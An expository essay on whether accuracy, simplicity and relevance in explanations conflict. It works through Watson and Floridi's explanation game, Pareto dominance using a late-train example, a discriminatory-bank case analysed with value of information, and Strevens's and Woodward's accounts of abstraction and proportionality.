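# Whether accuracy, simplicity and relevance in explanations must be traded against each other

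## What it means for accuracy, simplicity and relevance to conflict

An explanation is an answer to a question about why something happened or why something is the way it is. The philosopher van Fraassen (1980) started from this idea in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, arguing that to understand explanations we have to understand why-questions. People usually want the answer to be accurate, simple enough to follow, and relevant to what they need to know.

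Researchers disagree about whether an explanation can be accurate, simple and relevant at once, most sharply in machine learning, where a computer program learns from past cases to predict new ones. The statistician Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off". Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, add relevance and score explanations on all three. Much of the disagreement arises because "accuracy", "simplicity" and "no trade-off" each have more than one meaning.

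### Three things called accuracy

In everyday use, an explanation is accurate if it is true. The explanation that a town flooded because the dam broke is accurate if the dam did break and its water flooded the town.

A model's predictive accuracy is how well it predicts cases it did not learn from. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, gives the usual definition as the average loss over a set of cases, where the loss measures how far each prediction is from the true value. For n cases with inputs xᵢ and true outcomes yᵢ, a model f has the average loss (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and a lower loss means higher accuracy. As Breiman points out, a model with too many parameters may fit the peculiarities of its own data and look more accurate than it is, so analysts set some data aside as a test set and measure the error there.

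Fidelity is how well an explanation of a model matches what that model does. Here the target (the thing to explain) is the model itself. Watson and Floridi insist that someone who asks why an algorithm refused a loan is asking about the algorithm, not about who actually repays loans.

One of their examples shows that the three can differ. Researchers trained a program to tell farm animals apart in photographs. It labelled every training picture correctly but mislabelled every horse in a later test set. In the training data, all the horse pictures and no others carried a small watermark, which the program had learned to look for. The explanation "The program labelled this a horse because of the watermark" has excellent fidelity, but the model's predictive accuracy on new horses was nil, and the explanation is worthless as an account of what makes an animal a horse. Conversely, Newtonian mechanics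 predicts the motion of billiard balls very well, although the theory is strictly speaking false.

Fidelity can refer to a model's outputs or to how it computes them. Rudin considers black-box models (models too complex, or too secret, for a person to follow) that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models don't explicitly use race, but they do use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box, could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that cites race, even though this would misdescribe how the black box computes them. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, want fidelity to cover both what a model computes and how. A figure such as "90 per cent fidelity"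 may measure only how well the outputs match.

So simplicity can conflict with accuracy in one sense and not in another. A three-rule model might predict as well as a huge one, even though a three-rule summary of the huge model badly misdescribes it.

### Simple in itself, or simple for someone

Some kinds of simplicity can be measured from the explanation alone, such as the number of rules, the length of the description or the number of free parameters. Watson and Floridi credit the parameter count to Karl Popper and note that statisticians have largely moved on to capacity measures. One of these, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can sort into two groups in every possible way.

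Ease of understanding, by contrast, depends on who is trying to understand. Watson and Floridi use "simplicity" only in this sense, and they doubt that simplicity independent of a mind makes sense. Ease of understanding also depends heavily on the units of the explanation. Suppose a program reads a handwritten 1 as a 7. An explanation in terms of individual pixels might contain as many items as one in terms of curves and edges, but hardly anyone could use the pixel explanation.

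The two kinds of simplicity are connected. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, as a reason why sparse models, those with few active terms, are often easier to follow, though she adds that sparsity is useful only in some domains. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, but that there is no evidence that it generally trades off against interpretability. Both statements can be true only because sparsity and interpretability are different. Anyone who shows that a model gets worse as its terms are removed has therefore shown a conflict between accuracy and short description, and still has to show that the people using the model needed it that short.

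### Relevance and the unstated contrast

An explanation can be accurate and simple but still not answer the question asked. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton attributes this to the form of many why-questions, "Why this rather than that?" Philosophers call the "that" the foil. In his example of a famine in India, the drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to stock food reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Both causes contributed to the famine, and the foil determines which one answers the question.

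Lipton's own proposal is that the answer must cite a difference: a cause on the side of the fact with nothing corresponding to it on the side of the foil. If Smith and Jones both had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a disease that syphilis causes. It did cause Smith's paresis all the same. (He concedes that the proposal is too simple as it stands. It says nothing yet about cases with several differences, for instance.)

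People rarely state the foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, by Besch and Gerstenberg, begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. In their experiment, 200 people read 15 short stories. One group chose the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three kinds of judgement also correlated strongly with one another, so the result is better evidence for this ranking than for any particular mental process.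 It does suggest that an explainer has to infer the foil from context and can get it wrong.

Shan reports in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that philosophers disagree about whether every scientific explanation is contrastive. Relevance does not depend on resolving that disagreement, since it only requires that many questions have a foil.

Relevance also depends on what the asker has to decide. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law forbids discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank turns down a poor black woman and tells her that the reason was her finances. Citing her race would be just as true and simple, and that is the answer she needs if she is deciding whether to sue.

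### Five explanations of a late train

At 8:20, a passenger is still waiting on the platform for her 8:05 train, which is normally punctual. She asks the clerk why it is late today rather than on time, and she has to decide whether to wait or catch a bus. A track switch jammed at 7:50, the train is stuck behind it, and the repair crew expects to free the switch by 8:40. The clerk has four possible answers. Their scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), are illustrative. Accuracy here means truth about the world, and simplicity means how easy the answer is for this passenger.

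| | Explanation | Accuracy | Simplicity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The complete signalling log for the morning | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | "It hasn't reached the previous station yet." | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | "A signal has failed up the line. Trains should move at about 8:40." | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | "Low wheel–rail adhesion is degrading headways this morning." | 1 | 2 | 2 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every desideratum and strictly better on at least one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) uses this definition to compare language models on accuracy and efficiency, and it works for any number of desiderata. C dominates D because it scores higher in all three columns, so nobody who could give answer C has a reason to give answer D. This holds even though A and B do not dominate D, since A is even harder to read than D and B is even less relevant.

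None of A, B and C dominates another. A, the log, is as true as B and more relevant, but far harder to take in. C is the most useful answer, but it contains a false claim about the signal, which is fine. The three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. Choosing between them is a trade-off, because switching from one to another gains something and gives something up.

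Whether one explanation dominates another depends only on the order of their scores within each column, not on how much weight each criterion gets. C dominates D, so it scores higher under any positive weights. Choosing among A, B and C does require deciding how much each criterion matters. With equal weights, their totals are 9, 11 and 13, so C ranks first. If accuracy counts three times as much as each of the others, the totals are 19, 21 and 19, so B ranks first.

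Now the clerk telephones the control room and can offer a fifth answer.

| | Explanation | Accuracy | Simplicity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | "A track switch has jammed up the line. Trains should move at about 8:40." | 5 | 5 | 5 |

E dominates the other four answers. It matches B on accuracy and simplicity and is more relevant. It differs from C by a few words, all of them true. E is now the only option on the frontier, so the conflict disappears, though it was real for a clerk who had only the first four answers. A trade-off always depends on which options are available, and adding options can remove it.

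*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the machine-learning case in the same terms. Requiring a model to be interpretable, meaning that a person can follow the model's own form, shrinks the set of models a developer may choose from. The best model in the smaller set cannot predict better than the best in the larger one, but it can predict equally well. The trade-off therefore arises only when none of the most accurate models is interpretable. Logic alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost, if any.

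### Improving two things at once

Making a model both more accurate and easier to follow does not refute the trade-off, though people sometimes argue that it does. If the clerk switches from D to C, all three scores go up, but A, B and C conflict exactly as before. D was below the frontier, where all three scores can improve at once. Refuting the trade-off would require something like E.

Crook and colleagues hold that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, given the same amount of development time. With more time, a team may find a model that is better on both counts. A team may therefore improve both qualities over a year and still have to choose between them in the week before the deadline.

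In practice, it is often hard to know whether an explanation is on the frontier. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses software that searches for equations to fit a set of data and returns those on the frontier between low error and low complexity, but this is only the frontier among the equations the search found. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) guarantees only that an explanation is not dominated by any other whose scores are within a chosen distance of its own. A much better explanation could still exist outside that distance.

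If the simpler of two models predicts worse, this shows only a difference between those two models, because the comparison may have left out a better simple model. Rudin criticizes comparisons that would set a decision-tree method from 1984 against a deep-learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

### What "there is no trade-off" can mean

According to Grote and Buchholz, a trade-off requires two conditions. Two desiderata must conflict, so that no option satisfies both, and the choice between the options must be hard, with each better than the other in some relevant respect. Their example is a government that wants to test a policy. A randomised trial gives the best evidence, but one group of participants has to go without a policy that seems better than what they have. If another design gave equally good evidence without the unfairness, there would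 be no trade-off.

Grote and Buchholz require a trade-off to involve a hard choice, so their notion is narrower than the one based on the frontier. Suppose the passenger has an operation booked for nine o'clock and E is not available. She will choose C over B without hesitation. She still gives up some accuracy, so B and C are both on the frontier, but on Grote and Buchholz's account she faces no trade-off. They add that they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. There is such a proof for certain statistical measures of fairness, but they suspect that interpretability is too vague or too dependent on context to allow one.

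Someone who denies a trade-off may therefore be making any of three claims. The strongest is that one option is the most accurate, the simplest and the most relevant, as E is. Establishing this claim requires producing that option.

A more modest claim is that the simpler option does lose something, but too little to matter. Rudin comes closest to this when she says that, for structured data with meaningful features, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between simple and complex models. Her other claim, that interpretability sometimes improves accuracy, belongs with the bolder claim. Supporting the modest claim requires measuring the loss and deciding how much loss would matter. Statistical significance can't settle the second question, because a small test set can fail to detect a serious loss. Even one extra error per hundred cases would affect 10,000 people in a programme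 that screens a million.

Someone who denies that two aims conflict may also mean that one plainly outweighs the other. Breiman gave the name "Occam's dilemma" to the conflict between simplicity and accuracy, yet he wrote that "from a goal-oriented statistical viewpoint, there is no Occam's dilemma". He advised going for predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. This implies that simplicity suffers but that the accuracy is worth the loss. Error rates alone cannot refute that judgement, because it is about what the model is for.

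Breiman and Rudin can thus both deny that there is a dilemma and still recommend opposite kinds of model. Rudin and her critics disagree less than it seems, since she denies that a trade-off is necessary, while Crook and colleagues assert one for some real-world tasks. Both claims can be true. If they are, the open questions are which tasks involve a trade-off and how much accuracy a simple model would lose on them.

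## A game that scores explanations on all three

The scores for the late-train explanations were only illustrative. To find out whether accuracy, simplicity and relevance conflict in a real case, we have to measure all three. Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game*, published online in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2020, proposes a way to do this using a game with two cooperating players. Alice wants to know why a black-box model f gave a particular output. Bob, who can run f as often as he likes, tries to explain the output to her. He succeeds if she can then predict what f would do in similar cases, within some margin of error.

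### What Alice and Bob bring

Alice has to specify a lot before the game starts. If she is asking about the program that reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, she names the foil by asking why it read a 7 rather than a 1. Otherwise Bob might answer that the figure has no closed loops, which explains why the program didn't read an 8 or a 9. She chooses a level of abstraction, meaning the kinds of things the explanation should mention, such as curves and edges instead of pixels. She lists the actions open to her, such as using the program or not using it, and assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about what caused the output. Finally, she needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each pair of an action and a hypothesis for how good it would be to take that action if that hypothesis were true.

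Bob brings one or more families of candidate models, such as rule lists or linear models with few terms, and a loss function for measuring errors. He also brings a kernel, which gives more weight to cases closer to the one Alice asked about. Without the kernel, he would be explaining f's behaviour everywhere rather than only near her case.

### A round, step by step

Bob first maps f's inputs and outputs into Alice's terms. The program chooses among ten digits, but Alice is asking about 1, so Bob reduces the output to "1" or "not 1". He might also merge the pixels into larger patches or, if f were a model of a disease, merge genes into biological pathways.

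Sometimes Alice suspects a factor that isn't among f's inputs. A lending model might use postcode but not race, even though postcode often predicts race well. Changing only an applicant's race would then leave f's output unchanged. Bob has to find outside data and train a second model that estimates race from postcode. This is much harder than explaining f, because he can't experiment on society as he can on f, and any errors in the second model carry over into his explanation.

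Next, Bob runs f on many inputs, maps the results into Alice's terms and fits a model g to them, which is his explanation. Alice asks what-if questions about it, such as "What if the figure had a bar through the middle?" Bob gives her g's answer and the size of g's error. After enough questions, Alice forms her own model, h, and can use it to predict g's answers without asking. She then updates the probabilities of her hypotheses and works out which action has the highest expected utility. Bob can repeat this with another g or another mapping, and each attempt gets its own three scores.

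### The three scores and the thresholds

The accuracy score is the error of g, the average loss when g predicts f's outputs. What Watson and Floridi call accuracy is therefore fidelity. The simplicity score is the error of h, the average loss when Alice predicts g's outputs. The relevance score is the expected utility of her best action a, given the evidence E from the round and her hypotheses c:

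maxₐ Σ P(c | E) · u(a, c)

Bob could make g perfectly accurate by copying f. Watson and Floridi imagine a network with a hundred layers of a million parameters each, which Bob explains by writing out the whole formula. The error of g is then zero, but Alice can't predict anything from the formula without a computer, so the error of h is large.

The simplicity score measures Alice's grasp of g, not of f, so she could learn a bad explanation perfectly. Bob wants Alice to predict f. Neither the accuracy score nor the simplicity score measures that directly, but together they limit how often she can be wrong. If g misclassifies 10 per cent of a set of cases and h disagrees with g on 5 per cent of that set, then Alice is wrong about f in at most 15 per cent of it.

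Alice and Bob also set a threshold for each score. Watson and Floridi multiply relevance by −1, so that lower is better on all three, and call an explanation satisfactory if

- the error of g is at most ε₁,
- the error of h is at most ε₂, and
- the irrelevance is at most ε₃.

An explanation can be on the Pareto frontier and still miss a threshold. Alice can then relax her thresholds or start again with different inputs. Several conflicting explanations may also pass all three thresholds, and choosing among those requires weights. (Watson and Floridi weight the scores equally but allow for other weights.)

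The relevance threshold, ε₃, is the hardest to interpret, because utilities have no natural zero. Adding ten to every number in Alice's utility table would change none of her decisions, but it would raise every relevance score by ten. A fixed ε₃ is therefore meaningful only for one particular table.

### When the game reaches the frontier

Watson and Floridi give three conditions under which the game converges on the frontier with probability one. The first is that the families of models available to Bob and Alice have finite VC dimension, a measure of capacity from statistical learning theory, so that the errors the players measure approach the true errors as the number of cases grows. The second is that every what-if question has a single answer that the players can determine. This condition is easy to meet for f's own inputs, since Bob can change one and run f again, but it may fail for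 outside factors such as race in the postcode example. The third is that Alice is rational and updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem, so that she has a best action with a definite expected utility.

The third condition requires a great deal of Alice. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) replies that idealised agents have been fruitful in economics and psychology, and that "Alice" can be a team of people with software. He adds that her utilities can come from a simple ranking of action-outcome pairs. But a ranking isn't enough, because it gives only the order of the utilities, and expected utility also depends on their sizes. For example, an action with equal chances of winning 5 and losing 1 is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the possible win were only 0.5, even though the ranking would be the same.

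Even when all three conditions hold, the players reach only the frontier for Alice's inputs, Bob's families of models and the mapping he chose. The claim that a round can run in polynomial time also excludes finding a good mapping. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The naive way to find a good mapping is to try every subset of the inputs, and d inputs have 2ᵈ subsets. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the number of subsets is 237 digits long.

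Watson and Floridi think that finding an adequate mapping may be NP-hard, in which case no known method solves it in polynomial time. Bob therefore has to restrict the search to mappings that might interest Alice, and they say the best way to do this depends on the case. Image recognition and genetics have conventions for simplifying inputs, but other fields may not. The convergence result doesn't help Bob with this step, which they call "perhaps the most consequential step in the entire game", because it applies only after he has taken it.

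### The bank that could cite either reason

The bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy illustrates how the scores work. Alice is now the poor black applicant it refused. Bob can offer two explanations, one citing only wealth and the other only race. Watson and Floridi assume that the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant | What the bank does | Wealth explanation predicts | Race explanation predicts |
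|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and white | lends | lends | lends |
| Rich and black | lends | lends | refuses |
| Poor and white | lends | refuses | lends |
| Poor and black | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Each explanation is wrong about one of the four kinds of applicant, so both have an error of 0.25. Alice can learn either one perfectly, so the error of h is 0 for both.

Alice is deciding whether to sue. If wealth was the reason for the refusal, suing costs her 1. If race was the reason, suing gains her 5. Not suing is worth 0 either way. She starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Watson and Floridi stipulate that whichever explanation she hears raises the probability of the matching hypothesis to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The expected utility of suing is then

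- after the wealth explanation: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
- after the race explanation: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

The relevance score uses her best action. After the wealth explanation, her best action is not to sue, so the score is 0 rather than −0.4. After the race explanation, the score is 4.4. The race explanation dominates the wealth explanation because it is equally accurate and simple but more relevant.

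Watson and Floridi call the bank's trick "counterfactual eclipse", in which a true and simple explanation overshadows one that matters more to the person asking. If regulators checked only accuracy and simplicity, a bank could keep a racist policy as long as the black applicants it refused also fell short in some other respect. Watson and Floridi wrote that no method then in use guarded against this.

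In this example, Bob can switch from the wealth explanation to the more relevant race explanation without losing any accuracy or simplicity. Watson and Floridi still think that accuracy and interpretability can conflict in other cases, because the best models for a given task may not include an interpretable one.

### Good news and useful news

Watson and Floridi's relevance score has a problem, which appears when we consider what Alice would have done without an explanation. At even odds, suing is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2, so she would have sued. They don't make this comparison, but it uses only their numbers.

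| | No explanation | Wealth explanation | Race explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that race was the reason | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of suing | 2 | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| Expected utility of not suing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What Alice does | sues | doesn't sue | sues |
| Relevance score | 2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Gain from changing her decision | none | 0.4 | 0 |

The last row shows how much higher Alice's expected payoff is, under her new beliefs, with her new decision than with her old one. The wealth explanation stops her from bringing a lawsuit that she now expects would lose her 0.4. The race explanation makes her more confident, but she was going to sue anyway, so she gains nothing from it. If relevance means improving her decision, the ranking reverses and the wealth explanation comes out ahead of the race explanation.

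The same thing happens in the example Watson and Floridi use to introduce expected utility. Jones is deciding whether to pack an umbrella. Packing it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth −2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. With even odds of rain he packs it, for an expected utility of 0. A forecast then puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent, so he leaves the umbrella at home, which is now worth −0.2, while packing it would be worth −0.8. He is 0.6 better off for changing his decision, but the forecast's relevance score is −0.2, lower than the 0 he had without a forecast. A forecast of 90 per cent would score 0.8 even though it wouldn't change his decision.

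The relevance score measures how good someone's prospects look once they believe the explanation, so it mixes useful news with good news. Race is good news for Alice because it means she probably has a strong case, and rain is good news for Jones because the umbrella in his bag will be useful.

Decision theorists have a measure that separates the two. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of information as the expected utility of the best decisions someone can make with a signal, averaging over everything the signal might turn out to be, minus that of the best decision without it. Suppose Alice is about to hear one of the two explanations and doesn't know which. Each must have a probability of one half for her average belief afterwards to equal her belief beforehand. With the explanation she expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 4.4 = 2.2, and without it she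 expects 2. The value of information is 0.2, which is also the average of the gains of 0.4 and 0.

This measure gives a value to a source of explanations, not to a single answer. A source is worth consulting only if its answers depend on the facts. If the bank cites finances to every poor black applicant whatever its real reason, its answer carries no information. If Alice knew this, she would keep her probabilities at 0.5 and sue. The stipulated drop to 0.1 makes sense only if she trusts whoever is explaining. In the game she can, because Bob is on her side. The bank example needs one of two versions that Watson's thesis leaves for future work, one in which Bob pursues interests of his own and another in which a third player, Carol, competes with him to give Alice the better explanation.

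### What the bank's rule actually was

Value of information doesn't settle the bank example either, because both calculations treat wealth and race as hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Under the bank's rule both are true, since Alice would have got the loan if she had been rich or if she had been white. Race therefore made a difference to the decision, and if that is enough to win in court, suing is worth 5.

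The wealth explanation therefore leaves Alice 5 worse off, because she drops a case that she would have won. The apparent gain of 0.4 depends on a false belief that the explanation gave her. The race explanation leaves her no better or worse off than no explanation would. So Watson and Floridi are right that the race explanation is better, but they score it higher for the wrong reason. It is better because the wealth explanation misleads her, not because the race explanation improves her decision. It might also improve her decision if she were less confident at the start. With an initial probability of 0.1 that race was the reason, she would have dropped the case unless she received the race explanation.

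Bob also has a better answer than either: "The bank refused you because you are both poor and black. Being rich or white would have been enough." This matches the bank's decision for all four kinds of applicant, so its error is 0 instead of 0.25. It is one clause longer, but Alice could presumably learn it just as well. If it convinces her that race made a difference, its relevance score is 5. It would then dominate both one-factor explanations, much as the answer from the clerk's telephone call dominated all the others. Bob had to choose between wealth and race only because his explanations were limited to one factor.

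### Later work that uses the asker's utilities

Watson (2021) later built the relevance score into a working method in *Rational Shapley Values*. Shapley values, a popular way of explaining predictions, divide a prediction among the model's inputs by comparing it with a baseline, usually the average prediction. Watson instead lets the person asking choose the comparison group. He calls the resulting explanation rational if no other group would give that person a higher expected utility from their best action.

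One of Watson's examples, an imaginary loan applicant named Ruth, shows why the comparison group matters. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.74. Ruth scores 0.73, and the average applicant scores 0.70. Ordinary Shapley values would explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she failed. Watson therefore compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. In this comparison, the length of her loan counted against her, while the amount counted slightly in her favour. Ruth would be equally happy to shorten the loan or to borrow less, so the explanation helps her choose between them.

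However, the score can't measure this benefit, because in Watson's formula the probability of approval is the same whichever change Ruth makes. Shortening the loan and borrowing less therefore always have the same expected utility. The score could measure what the explanation did for her only if the probability depended on the action.

Another of his examples repeats the problem from the bank example. COMPAS is a program that courts in several US states use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its makers keep the code secret, so Watson trained a substitute on public data and explained the substitute's predictions. He considers a 21-year-old black defendant with one prior offence, rated as high-risk, who is deciding whether to sue. The utilities and the even odds are the same as Alice's. Under both ordinary Shapley values and Watson's version, the defendant should sue. Watson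 prefers his own version because it makes bias look more probable and so gives a higher expected reward. But the defendant would have sued without any explanation, so neither version changes the decision. The extra confidence would matter only if the defendant had more options, such as paying for a better lawyer.

A method that searches for the explanation with the highest expected reward also invites confirmation bias, since people could keep changing the comparison group until they found an answer they liked. Watson has three replies. There may be no cases that fit the comparison they want. If there are only a few, the results will be unstable, and a proper statistical test should show it. And everyone has to state which group they chose, so others can object. These are sensible safeguards against a dishonest user, but the method would still steer an honest user with plenty of data towards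 the comparison with the highest expected reward.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by scoring decisions against what is actually true. They first show that an explanation computed only from a case's features and the model's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can still help people, who don't extract everything from the information in front of them. Alice doesn't know the bank's rule, so an explanation that reveals it could teach something even to an ideal reasoner in her position.

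Guo and colleagues distinguish how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people's own decisions have missed, and how much people gain when they see the explanation. They applied this to two earlier experiments in which people made judgements with the help of a model. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from what the highlighting revealed about the model.

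In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People's own judgements already captured nearly everything the explanations could have added, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study.

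## Leaving out detail without saying anything false

Relevance, one of the three scores in the game between Alice and Bob, can also guide what to leave out. If an outcome didn't depend on some detail, an explanation without that detail is simpler and just as true. Philosophers of science call omitting detail without asserting anything false "abstraction", and the philosopher Michael Strevens has worked out a step-by-step procedure for it.

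### Strevens's procedure

Strevens's *Depth* (2008) starts from a causal model, a set of true statements about laws and conditions that together entail the event being explained. The entailment has to follow the process that actually produced the event. Suppose a cannonball breaks a window. A full model would include the ball's mass (10 kilograms), its exact speed, the thickness of the glass and the laws of mechanics. It could also include the gravitational pull of Mars, which shifts the ball's path by an immeasurably small amount.

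Strevens deletes a statement from the model and checks whether the remaining ones still entail that the glass breaks. They do when he deletes the statement about Mars, so he leaves it out. He can't delete the ball's mass, because a ball weighing a gram might have bounced off, but he can state it less exactly. If any ball of at least 1 kilogram would have broken the glass at that speed, "at least 1 kilogram" can replace "10 kilograms". Anything that weighs 10 kilograms also weighs at least 1 kilogram, so the new statement must be true if the old one was. A true model therefore stays true however many such replacements he makes.

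A description can be weakened too far. "Either a heavy ball hit the window or a soprano shattered it with a high note" is also true and covers even more cases, but it is a worse explanation. The procedure therefore selects the model with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Depth*. Cohesion requires that all the cases a model covers bring about the outcome by the same kind of causal process, which rules out combining the ball and the soprano. Strevens calls the result an explanatory kernel. According to *Explanatory Games*, an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, his standard is that no part of the causal story is missing and every part included made a difference.

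Hall's *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth* criticizes cohesion and the idea of causal entailment. The procedure depends heavily on both, since causal entailment determines which details can be removed and cohesion determines where the weakening stops. Two people who agree on all the physics could still disagree about whether a thrown brick and a cannonball break a window by the same kind of process, and they would then reach different kernels. Both kernels would be true, so the disagreement would only be about how general the explanation should be.

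The procedure also assumes that explaining something means tracing its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that Strevens's account makes this claim for all explanations of why or how something happens, at least in an extended sense of "causal". *Explanatory Games* gives microeconomics as a counterexample, because microeconomics textbooks derive prices from the assumption that people and firms maximise something under constraints, without discussing causes. If that is right, economists need some other test of which details they can leave out.

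### The pigeon and the picture

Stephen Yablo gave the best-known example of too much detail in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. Yablo argued that the cause was the triangle's being red, not its being scarlet, because being red is more "proportional" to the effect. *Proportionality* (2021) explains that an explanation that cites scarlet is too specific, since it doesn't convey that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red.

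The philosopher James Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree. For him, both claims can be true, but the one about red is better. In his reply to Christopher Hitchcock's commentary *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he says that proportionality concerns how fully a causal claim represents the ways the effect depends on the cause.

In Hitchcock's example, a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off the wall, where anything over 20 pounds would have fallen. We can work out what a 25-pound picture would have done from "It fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds", but not from "It fell because it weighed 32 pounds". We can also work it out from "It weighed 32 pounds, and the hook holds only 20", which gives the exact weight. The second explanation therefore fails because it omits the limit, and the exact weight is merely unnecessary.

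If an explanation loses nothing by including extra detail, proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red" to a complete physical description of Sophie and the triangle. Woodward accepts this in his later work, where proportionality permits coarse descriptions but does not require them. Nobody ever has the complete physical description, as he points out, so the argument for the simpler explanation is partly practical.

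### Who decides how much detail is relevant

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account can't explain why less detailed explanations are sometimes best. She objects that the explanation it favours depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose the triangle could only have been scarlet or cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so "scarlet" matches her behaviour as well as "red" does.

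A natural reply is that the alternatives should include every colour the triangle might have had. "Scarlet or not scarlet" then fails and "red or not red" passes, because Sophie pecks at red targets that aren't scarlet. But Franklin-Hall argues that, under this version of the account, the best explanations are almost empty. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin. She may then peck even when the target isn't red, so the explanation has to become "a red target or a tickle". If we keep adding triggers, it becomes "Something happened that makes Sophie peck", which is true and simple but useless.

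Strevens could use cohesion to rule out the combination of targets and tickles. Woodward compares only the causal claims under consideration, so someone has to choose them, and the questioner's foil can help. Either colour word is acceptable to someone who asks why Sophie pecked at this triangle rather than at the cyan one, but someone deciding which targets to buy for the next experiment needs "red".

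In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (2015), Franklin-Hall proposes that a trade-off between abstraction and stability provides a principled way to make the choice, so it isn't just a matter of interests. An explanation is stable if the connection between cause and effect would survive changes in the circumstances. "The match lit because someone struck it" is abstract, but the connection fails where there is no oxygen. Mentioning the oxygen makes the explanation more stable and less abstract. Where oxygen is always present, the gain in stability is small, which may be why people usually don't mention it. But the match did depend on the oxygen, so people leave out more than Strevens's deletion test allows.

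The philosopher David Kinney (2018) gives interests a larger role in *Getting the Details Just Right*, where he argues that the best amount of detail depends partly on the context and on what the audience cares about. His argument concerns causes that only change the probability of an effect. Suppose Sophie pecks at 95 per cent of scarlet targets and 85 per cent of other red ones, and half of the red targets are scarlet. The shade now makes a small difference, so leaving it out loses some information.

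Whether the loss matters depends on the decision. Kinney measures the worth of extra detail by its value to someone with a particular choice to make. Suppose a gambler can bet on each red target, winning 1 if Sophie pecks and losing 1 if Sophie doesn't. The bet is worth 0.9 on average for a scarlet target and 0.7 for any other red one, so she should always bet, and knowing the shade is worth nothing to her. If she instead loses 9 when Sophie doesn't peck, the bet is worth 0.5 for scarlet and −0.5 for other reds. Without knowing the shade, she can expect to break even. Knowing it, she can bet only on scarlet and make 0.25 per target on average.

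Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo add that people often prefer a compressed generalisation even when a more detailed one would capture more of what the effect depends on. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, they compare this to lossy compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding detail few viewers would notice. They also note that Woodward himself speaks of moving to higher-level theories without "significant" loss of information. If small losses are acceptable, someone has to decide which losses are small enough. The causal facts alone can't decide this, because Sophie's shade was worth 0 for one bet and 0.25 for the other.

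### When the simplification is false

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in an explanation, such as the assumption that a plane is frictionless. Deleting or weakening true statements cannot produce a falsehood, so idealisations need a separate defence.

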